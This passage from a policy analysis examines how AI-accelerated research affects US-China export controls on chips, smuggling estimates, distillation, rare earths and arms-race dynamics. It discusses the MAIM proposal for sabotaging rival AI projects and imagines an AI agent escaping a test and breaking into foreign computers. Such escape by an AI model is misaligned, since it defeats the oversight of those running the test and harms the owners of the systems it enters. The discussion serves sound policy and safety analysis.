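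Being second also matters less in medicine than in weapons or AI chips, because a country can usually buy or license a drug developed elsewhere. This may change in an epidemic, when governments keep scarce vaccines for their own people. A state then needs factories that can switch quickly to a new product, and a better design model can't replace them.

### Materials

A lead in predicting materials is hard to keep. Google DeepMind published the crystal structures that its GNoME model rated as stable, so Chinese laboratories can try to make these materials as easily as American laboratories can. The ability to turn a material into a product is harder to copy because it depends on equipment, suppliers and years of practice.

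Even if discovery were six times as fast, a material would reach the market only about two years sooner. A state that didn't speed up discovery but shortened every later stage by a third would save slightly more time. It could save even more by starting from a discovery someone else published.

Researchers at the University of Texas showed in the 1990s that lithium iron phosphate, a battery material, works as an electrode, but Chinese companies now make nearly all of it. They had the factories, the suppliers and a large domestic market for electric cars. If an AI system in an American laboratory found the next such material, that alone would not change where companies produce such materials.

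China's position is strongest in processing. The International Energy Agency reported in 2025 that China was the leading refiner of 19 of 20 strategic minerals, with an average market share of about 70%. Other countries have many of the ores, but they would need years to build refineries and train people to run them. AI could help them find better refining processes or substitutes for scarce minerals, but either would still have to be tested and scaled up, which is slow.

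Western companies control the slow steps for some other materials. China's C919 airliner entered service in 2023 with engines from CFM, a joint venture between an American and a French company. The hottest parts of a jet engine need special alloys and precise casting. AI might help Chinese engineers find a better alloy within months, but they would still have to learn to reliably cast blades from it and run the engines for thousands of hours before airlines could use them.

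## Can export controls slow a rival's research?

US export controls have probably slowed China's development of the most advanced AI models, but they do much less to slow a laboratory that uses AI to design chips, drugs or materials. Such a laboratory can download an open-weight model and run it on a few servers. The main screening in ElementsClaw's search for superconductors, for example, took only 28 hours of computing. Developing a leading AI model takes many thousands of chips running for months, and that many chips are harder to obtain unnoticed.

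The table lists the main inputs that the United States and China restrict.

| Input | Can a rival replace it? | Can a rival get around the controls? |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Partly, with weaker Chinese chips | Yes, by smuggling |
| Rented chips abroad | Partly, as above | Perhaps, by hiding who the customer is |
| Chip design software | Partly, and AI can help to write it | Old copies keep working, but updates are hard to get |
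| Lithography machines | Hardly | Rarely, because they are huge and need the maker's engineers |
| AI models | Yes, with open-weight models a few months behind | Yes, through false accounts |
| Biological data and services | Mostly, from domestic hospitals and suppliers | Data are easy to copy |
| Rare earths (from China) | Slowly, with new mines and refineries | Partly, through other countries |

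### Chips

Since October 2022, American companies have needed a licence to sell the most advanced AI chips to China, and for three years the government's default was to refuse. Nvidia responded with the H20, a chip designed to stay within the limits. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts its arithmetic power at about 15% of the newer H200's, but the H20 moves data quickly, which makes it good at running trained models. The Commerce Department restricted the H20 too in April 2025 and reversed that decision in July, but China then limited imports.

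In December 2025 President Trump allowed sales of the H200 to approved Chinese buyers, with a quarter of the revenue going to the US government. The department has since approved nearly 900,000 advanced chips, according to *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026). But Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China under the new licences by November.

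### The rule on remote access

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could generally rent restricted chips abroad if neither the chips' owner nor the owner's parent company was based in China. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) ("China gets around US sanctions through the cloud"), citing the South China Morning Post, puts this rented computing power at the equivalent of one million Nvidia H100 chips in 2026. Before the new rule, it was expected to reach the equivalent of 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

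The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricts remote access to advanced chips. The Commerce Department released the rule on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if they know it will supply a significant amount of computing power to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. A data centre that later takes on such customers also needs a licence, and one that already had them must get a licence by 17 February 2027. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media.

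It also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the department sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies with an American parent are exempt if they report their shipments.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for a "significant" amount as 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 does 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so the threshold corresponds to:

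$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{1{,}979\times 8}\approx 758\ \text{H100s}$$

To rent a million H100s without crossing the rule's threshold, Chinese companies would have to spread them over more than 1,300 data centres. These could not be linked, because the rule counts linked data centres as one.

The rule depends on what the exporter knows about a data centre's customers, which is a weakness. It also controls the chips but not their rental. *The China syndrome* compares this to a law that licenses the sale of printing presses but does not cover who may use them. The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department license the rental. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, but the Senate had not passed it by early December.

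### How many chips do smugglers move?

On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", as Mollman (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. Nvidia had previously said it had no evidence of this. Huang maintained that the company had complied with the law, and wrote in the *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) that no company could stop smuggling alone. Nvidia has developed software to help locate its chips.

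Much of the hearing was about Megaspeed, a company in Singapore that rented Nvidia chips to Alibaba and other Chinese firms. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 chips, and in a 2025 audit Nvidia could not find about 50,000 of them. Nvidia later said it had located "substantially" all of them, and Megaspeed denies smuggling, so the audit is a reason to suspect smuggling but does not prove it.

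Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the most detailed estimate of the computing power smuggled into China. It adds up the cases in indictments and press investigations, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. It then adjusts for false allegations and undetected smuggling, assuming that investigators had most likely found about a quarter of all smuggling, and reaches a median of 530,000. A separate estimate, based on the number of dealers in China and how much each sells, gives 700,000. Combining the two gives a median of 660,000, roughly a third of the computing power in China, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

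The range is wide because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Trade statistics offer a partial check. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Records of the same trade often differ, but rarely by a factor of six. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) traces likely routes through Chinese universities and Southeast Asian traders.

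Davidson and Houlden's median values imply that a country that lost a third of its computing power for experiments would improve its AI software about 11% more slowly, or about 22% more slowly if AI did all the research. Stopping all smuggling would therefore slow Chinese AI research meaningfully, but wouldn't bring it close to a halt.

### Design software and chipmaking machines

The United States has used controls on EDA software sparingly. In August 2022 it began requiring a licence for software that designs gate-all-around transistors, the type used in the newest manufacturing processes. In late May 2025 it told Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens that they needed a licence for EDA sales to China in general, but it dropped the requirement about five weeks later as part of a trade truce. The requirement was too brief to do much harm to chip projects that take years, but it gave Chinese designers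 a strong reason to want a domestic alternative, such as the tool chain that Huawei presented in November 2026.

Controls on lithography machines are harder to get around, as China's long effort to build an EUV machine shows. The Netherlands has never licensed ASML to sell EUV machines to China, and since 2023 it has also required licences for the better immersion DUV machines. The proposed MATCH Act would press allies to adopt stricter American limits. The United States has leverage because ASML's machines contain American technology, including light sources developed in California.

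The Dutch government strongly objects to the MATCH Act. People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise" and that the EU's trade commissioner also voiced serious concerns. People's Daily is the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, but *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage* (Stan, 2026) reports similar Dutch criticism. The House still added the MATCH Act and two bills on chip exports to its annual defence bill. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported on 8 December that Congress was on track to pass them within days.

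### The models themselves

A government can also restrict finished AI models. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to suspend Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic had to withdraw both models until 1 July, according to the legal publication Lawfare. For those 19 days, the order also cut off researchers in allied countries, while Chinese laboratories could still use open-weight models.

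A rule from January 2025 would have created a permanent export category for the parameters of the most advanced closed models. The government never enforced it, and the November 2026 rule formally removed the category. A state that steals a model's parameters bypasses export licensing, so protecting them depends mainly on the companies' security.

Distillation is even harder to control because it needs only a model's answers, which are ordinary text. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, all Chinese companies, of distilling its models through more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If each exchange contained 2,000 tokens, the total would be 32 billion tokens, or about 0.2% of the 15.5 trillion Moonshot used to train its Kimi K2 model. Distillation can teach a model to handle difficult tasks, but it doesn't replace the rest of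 the training or the chips needed for it.

American companies can limit distillation by blocking suspicious accounts and hiding the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026) cites a CNBC report that such limits, together with tighter access to Nvidia chips, could widen the gap between leading American and Chinese models through 2027. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese industry expert, told Tao that the gap "could persist for quite some time". The article appeared in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper with little reason to exaggerate the effect of American controls.

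### Biology

American restrictions on biotechnology cover equipment, data and suppliers. In January 2025 the Commerce Department restricted exports of certain machines that analyse cells and proteins, partly because they produce data that can be used to train AI models. Since April 2025 a Justice Department rule has barred Americans from giving China, or companies it controls, access to genetic data on more than 100 Americans. Chinese researchers can collect similar data at home, although losing access to foreign databases would leave them with somewhat less varied data.

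The BIOSECURE Act, which became law in December 2025, bars federal agencies from buying equipment or services from listed Chinese biotechnology companies, and from contracting with firms that use them for federal work. This reduces the Chinese suppliers' income but, unlike an export control, does not restrict what Chinese laboratories can buy. It could also slow American drug developers, many of whom rely on Chinese contractors to make and test molecules. In a 2024 survey by the trade association BIO, companies said that switching manufacturers could take up to eight years. The law partly allows for this by exempting existing contracts for five years.

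### China's controls on rare earths

China has similar control over rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets, lasers and chipmaking equipment. In April 2025 it began to require export licences for seven of them and for magnets that contain them. Within weeks, some car factories in other countries had to stop production. In October 2025 China announced much broader rules, including case-by-case review of exports used to make advanced chips, but suspended them for a year after Trump met President Xi Jinping.

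The United States responded to China's restrictions much as China responded to chip controls, by starting to build a substitute, which will take years. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense agreed to buy a $400 million stake in MP Materials, which runs a rare-earth mine in California, and guaranteed it a minimum price. The company planned to start up a new magnet factory in 2028.

### Do controls buy time?

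Supporters of strict controls argue that these measures give the United States time, which matters more as AI speeds up research. According to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, Anthropic and many other supporters expect AI to take over much of its own development soon, and think the United States has only a short time to use its lead in computing power. They also argue that the United States can risk slowing its own development for safety only if China slows down too. The think tank IFP estimates that, because Nvidia's suppliers have limited capacity, each H200 made for export uses capacity that could have produced 1.7 times as much computing performance in newer chips.

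Huang and other critics reply that controls push China to become self-sufficient sooner, and that the United States would have more influence if China depended on American chips. AI strengthens this objection because it can help China design substitutes.

A simple example shows how both effects can matter. Suppose a control cuts a rival's research speed by a quarter until the rival has built a substitute, which takes three years to design and five to build and test. Over those eight years, the rival loses two years of ordinary progress. If AI makes all research and design four times faster, the substitute takes only 5.75 years. But the rival now loses a full year of ordinary progress every year, or 5.75 years in total, which is almost three times as much as without AI.

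The lead lasts for less calendar time, though. A rival working four times as fast needs only about 17 months to make up 5.75 years of ordinary progress, compared with two years in the slow case. Faster research therefore makes controls more valuable mainly to a leader that can use its extra capability immediately.

The control's effect also depends on how much AI speeds up building the substitute. If the substitute took two years instead of 5.75, the rival would lose two years of ordinary progress, no more than in the slow case, and could make that up in six months. AI is more likely to shorten the work this much for design software than for lithography machines.

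### What would settle the question?

Rhodium Group modelled the ratio of American to Chinese computing power under two scenarios. In the looser scenario, Chinese companies are allowed to rent chips through American cloud providers. In the stricter one, the United States enforces its rules on renting and smuggling and stops licensing exports of the H200 chip.

| US policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
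|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Stricter | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

If controls don't affect how quickly Chinese production grows, the stricter policy gives the United States a larger advantage in every column. But if strict controls make production grow quickly, the American advantage in 2030 is fivefold, the same as under the looser policy with slow growth. The dispute is therefore largely about whether controls cause China to build more chips than it otherwise would.

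Market shares can't show whether export controls slow China's research, because keeping Nvidia out would raise Chinese companies' share even if domestic factories made no more chips. *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling* (Mills, 2026) reports that Chinese companies supplied 41% of China's AI servers in 2025, while Nvidia's share had fallen from about 95% in 2022 to 55%. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping the controls, estimates that Huawei will produce 2% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2027, down from about 5% in 2025, even if Huawei makes five times as many chips.

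Better evidence would come from cases in which the United States relaxes a control. If Chinese companies then return to American suppliers and invest less in domestic ones, controls were driving the substitution. So far, the H200 case suggests they were not, since deliveries remained small after Washington approved large sales, and China had already restricted imports of the H20. China seems to want self-sufficiency whether or not the United States sells it chips, which weakens the critics' case. But the H200 is only one product, and Chinese buyers may have stayed away because they expected Washington to change its mind again.

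The remote-access rule could test the other side's argument. If controls slow China's progress, Chinese models should fall further behind on private benchmarks in the year after February 2027, when existing data centres will need licences. If the gap stays the same even though Chinese companies have clearly lost rented computing power, better algorithms or domestic chips must be making up the difference. Researchers would also need to know how much time AI saves the Chinese engineers who build chips and machines, which nobody outside those companies has measured.

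## Does faster research make arms races and crises more likely?

Faster research probably makes arms races and crises more likely, because governments get less time to notice what a rival is doing and to respond. The danger is greatest with software, which a state can use as soon as the software works. Most new chips, drugs and materials need years of testing and manufacturing before they could affect a war.

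### From faster research to a crisis

Suppose a state secretly starts a weapon project that needs six years of research. Its rival takes a year to discover the project, a year to agree on a response and two years to develop a defence, so the defence is ready two years before the weapon. Now suppose AI makes research four times faster on both sides. The weapon takes 18 months and the defence six, but the rival's spies still need a year to discover the project and its parliament still needs a year to agree on a response, so the defence is ready a year after the weapon.

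To illustrate the pressure on leaders, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the past century happening ten times faster. The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would probably have been very different and "filled with far more risks". Faster research wouldn't shorten a crisis by itself, since leaders could still negotiate for 13 days. But they would have less time if the balance of power shifted noticeably during the talks. A paper on international security published by OpenAI warns that nothing has prepared institutions for "a century of military science occurring every decade". In *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future*, Brandt and Segal report that almost all the foreign policy experts surveyed think governments are already failing to keep pace with AI.

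A government may also fear that it will never catch up with a rival. If AI makes the rival's research much faster than the government's own, the gap in capability grows every month. The government may then join the race at once, even if it considers the race dangerous.

A state that can't catch up may try to stop the leader instead. It would have to act before the new capability works, because a later attack might fail or bring a crushing response. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) mentions that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It never did so, and China tested its first bomb in 1964.

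Governments that fear theft or sabotage hide their projects, so their rivals have to guess at their progress. China's prototype EUV machine, for instance, existed for most of a year before Reuters reported it. Military planners tend to assume the worst, because underestimating a rival could be disastrous, and their preparations then alarm the other side.

A race also gives developers a reason to cut safety testing short. If a developer is three months ahead and its safety tests take four months, it loses its lead unless its rival tests as thoroughly. Before the first atomic bomb test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in an AI race might accept a 10% or higher risk of losing control of an AI system rather than fall behind.

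### Why states that want peace still arm

States can end up in an arms race even if none of them wants to attack. No world government protects them, so each tries to protect itself, and its new weapons make the others less safe. The others arm in response, and all of them spend more and are less secure. The political scientist John Herz named this the security dilemma in 1950. Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that it is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when nobody can tell whether a weapon is meant for attack or defence. Dual-use research is hard to classify as either, because a virus laboratory or an AI model that finds security flaws can be used for both.

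The commitment problem explains why a state might go further and start a war. War destroys things that both sides value, so both would usually prefer some deal to fighting. James Fearon pointed out in 1995 that such a deal can still fail if one side will soon be much stronger, because that side can't credibly promise not to use its new strength.

Faster research can make war more likely by shifting power between states in a year or two instead of a decade. Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting, whoever won. State B has a 50% chance of winning this year but only a 20% chance next year, because state A is about to finish a new weapon. Fighting is therefore worth 40 to B now and 10 next year. A could promise B a permanent share worth 45, which would leave both better off than a war. But once A has its weapon, it could break the promise and offer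 only 10, so B may prefer to fight now. If the same shift took ten years, B's chance of winning would fall by only three percentage points a year, and A could make up for that with a small concession each year.

### A race in numbers

A simple game shows when two states, A and B, would race for a powerful new capability. Each decides whether to race or hold back. The table shows how good each outcome is for each state, with A's result first.

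| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 8 |
| A races | 8, 0 | 4, 4 |

A should hold back if it is sure that B will, because holding back is then worth 10 and racing 8, but it should race if it expects B to race, because racing is then worth 4 and holding back 0. If A thinks B will hold back with probability *q*, holding back is worth 10*q* on average, and racing is worth 8*q* + 4(1 − *q*). Holding back is therefore better only if A thinks the probability that B will hold back is more than two thirds.

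The larger the prize for racing alone, the more A must trust B not to race. If the prize is 9 instead of 8, A should hold back only if it is more than 80% sure that B will too. If the prize is above 10, A and B each do better by racing, no matter what the other does. Both then race and get 4, although each would get 10 if neither raced.

They can still avoid the race if they can watch each other. Suppose each state holds back unless it discovers that the other is racing, in which case it races too. A state that races in secret then gets 4 if its rival discovers this in time, and the full prize *P* if not. With a chance of discovery *v*, it can expect:

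$$4v + P(1-v)$$

Suppose a rival's spies have a 5% chance each month of discovering a secret project. If the project takes two years, they have a 71% chance of discovering it before it is finished. If AI shortens the project to six months, that chance falls to 26%.

| Prize for racing alone | Chance of discovery | Expected result of racing in secret | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 71% | About 7 | Hold back |
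| 14 | 26% | About 11 | Race |
| 30 | 71% | About 12 | Race |
| 30 | 90% | About 7 | Hold back |

Faster research can therefore start a race even if the prize stays the same. But AI could also help the spies. If it raised their monthly chance of discovering a project to 20%, they would have a 74% chance of discovering one that lasts six months, and with a prize of 14, holding back would again be the better choice.

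The numbers are invented, and real leaders may rate the outcomes differently. Those who think racing is safe would rate a race between the two states higher than 4, which makes them more willing to start one. The game also leaves out false alarms. A state that wrongly believes its rival is racing will start racing, the rival will respond, and both will drop from 10 to 4.

### Deterrence by sabotage

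In a strategy paper, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argue that no great power would let a rival use AI to gain complete dominance or risk losing control of a superintelligent system. It would sabotage the rival's project first, and because every state can expect this, none has a good reason to attempt such a project. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. They worry most about fully automated AI research, which could give one state a lasting lead.

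A state could escalate against a rival's AI project in steps. It might start by spying on developers' messages, then use hackers or bribed employees to secretly damage a model during training. If that failed, it could launch an open cyberattack on a data centre's power or cooling, then bomb the data centre, and finally threaten other targets. Building the data centre underground would take three to five times as long and offer only limited protection, since insiders could still sabotage it.

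To keep the standoff stable, Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to make these steps known in advance and to build large data centres far from cities. They also want rivals to inspect each other's facilities, so that nobody attacks a data centre that only runs a chatbot for consumers.

In a 2025 commentary, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the think tank RAND questioned the analogy between nuclear deterrence and Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Under nuclear deterrence, a state is threatened with retaliation if it attacks, while under MAIM it is threatened when it has so far only done research. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that they are describing a situation that already exists, not calling for attacks. They also think bombing would probably be unnecessary because cyberattacks could be enough.

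*Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats deterrence as a promising alternative to a race but doubts that sabotage could do more than slow AI development. It also warns that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, states could deter each other only by threatening missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. The first objection does little to weaken the case for MAIM, since its inventors don't want the standoff to last for decades and hope it will give states time to agree on inspections. As for the second, they think it implausible that companies could keep out a superpower's spies. Trying would take years and drive away many foreign researchers.

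Hendrycks and colleagues recommend covert sabotage partly because training often goes wrong by itself, which makes an attack hard to recognise. This can also weaken the plan as a deterrent, because a threat deters only if the target knows about it. A developer who blames a failed run on a software error will try again. There is also a risk of escalation, since a government that expects sabotage may blame a rival for an ordinary error and retaliate.

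### How well does the nuclear comparison fit?

Most of the research that AI speeds up is civilian, which makes it quite different from a nuclear weapons programme.

| | Nuclear weapons | AI-assisted research |
|---|---|---|
| Who does the work | Mainly governments | Mainly companies and universities |
| Key input | Highly enriched uranium or plutonium, with few civilian uses | AI chips, with countless civilian uses |
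| What outsiders can see | Test explosions and missile silos | Large data centres, but not what runs on them |
| What rivals gain from it | Nothing | Medicines, materials and published methods |

The last row of the table matters most for the game, because no government would hold back on cancer drugs or want its rival to. "Hold back" makes sense only for a few activities, such as automating AI research without safeguards or developing new pathogens. Sabotage makes just as little sense against civilian research, because a drug programme runs in dozens of hospitals and laboratories, and an attack on its computers would barely delay the trials.

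The comparison works better for AI chips. Like enriched uranium, they come from a few complicated plants, and a dangerous project needs a lot of them. But governments are far from keeping track of every chip, as the smuggling into China shows.

### Reasons for calm

Nuclear weapons also make it harder to turn a lead in research into dominance. A country that can still launch missiles from submarines can retaliate, even if its rival has much better chips and drones. To prevent this retaliation, the rival would have to find and destroy nearly all the submarines at once. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that AI could make the ocean "transparent", so that submarines would be easy to find. Even if AI designed a perfect sensor, a navy would still have to manufacture it, install it across an ocean and test it, probably where other countries could see the work.

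Trade may restrain governments too. Williams (2025), in *Winning the Defining Contest*, notes that the American and Chinese economies depend on each other in a way the American and Soviet economies never did, so a war would harm both countries far beyond the damage from the fighting. But each can also use this dependence to put pressure on the other, as China did with rare earths. Williams doesn't expect trade to end the rivalry and wants the United States to "run faster".

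Past scares have also turned out to be exaggerated. In 1958 American intelligence thought the Soviet Union might have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962. In September 1961, using satellite photographs, it put the number of launchers at 10 to 25. The "missile gap" never led to war, but it helped to justify an American build-up that eventually included 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev then sent missiles to Cuba, partly to make up for being so far behind. A mistaken belief that a rival is ahead can therefore cause a crisis, and satellite photographs did more to correct this one than reassurances did.

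How reassuring these precedents are depends on what AI becomes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* contrasts two views. If AI is a normal technology, the main risks are uneven adoption, unreliable systems, overreliance on them, and the spread of new capabilities to more groups. If it becomes an autonomous power, the main risks are that a few people control it or that nobody does. The arguments for calm are much stronger in the first case, because the speed of change would still depend on people and factories.

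The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel expects the world to be more dangerous if AI advances rapidly by 2030. In that case, the median expert sees a 15% chance that by 2100 a catastrophe of any cause will kill more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert attributes about two thirds of this risk to AI, compared with roughly 30% if progress is slow. The panel also expects cybercrime losses reported to the FBI to rise from nearly $21 billion in 2025 to $70 billion in 2031 with rapid progress, or $46 billion with slow progress. These losses don't measure conflict between states, but states and criminals exploit many of the same security flaws.

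The median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that rapid progress would leave at least four of the ten largest economies under authoritarian rule by 2040, up from two today. That would probably make secret projects harder to discover, because authoritarian governments face less scrutiny from parliaments and the press. None of these forecasts is specifically about war.

### What the United States and China have agreed

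At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to hold talks on AI and to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two governments expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The talks involve no commitment to slow AI development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026).

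The incident channel could stop a government from mistaking an accident for an attack, for example if an AI agent escaped from a test and broke into foreign computers. But by mid-November neither side had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen that month. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that they agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. This goes further than the understanding Xi reached with President Joe Biden in 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. However, Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has explained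 how the agreement will work. Taking part could mean choosing every target or merely approving an operation in advance.

These agreements don't let either government see what the other is developing, because each chooses what to report through an incident channel. Inspections of computing power would help more. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that chips could report their location to within tens or hundreds of kilometres by measuring signal delays, and that tamper-evident cameras could confirm they stay in their data centre. An AI inspector could examine the code the chips are running on site and report only whether the facility keeps to the agreement. Hendrycks and colleagues call this speculative, and Washington and Beijing have announced no such inspections. Export controls make inspections harder to negotiate, because China would have to reveal smuggled chips. The new American rule on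 remote access took effect in the same week as the Shenzhen meeting.

Biosecurity may be an easier place to start, because neither government wants terrorists to make a pathogen. Both could require all DNA suppliers to screen their orders, and each could check the other's suppliers by placing test orders, without entering any laboratory. Checking what a state does itself is much harder. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a very large weapons programme for most of the two decades after signing it.
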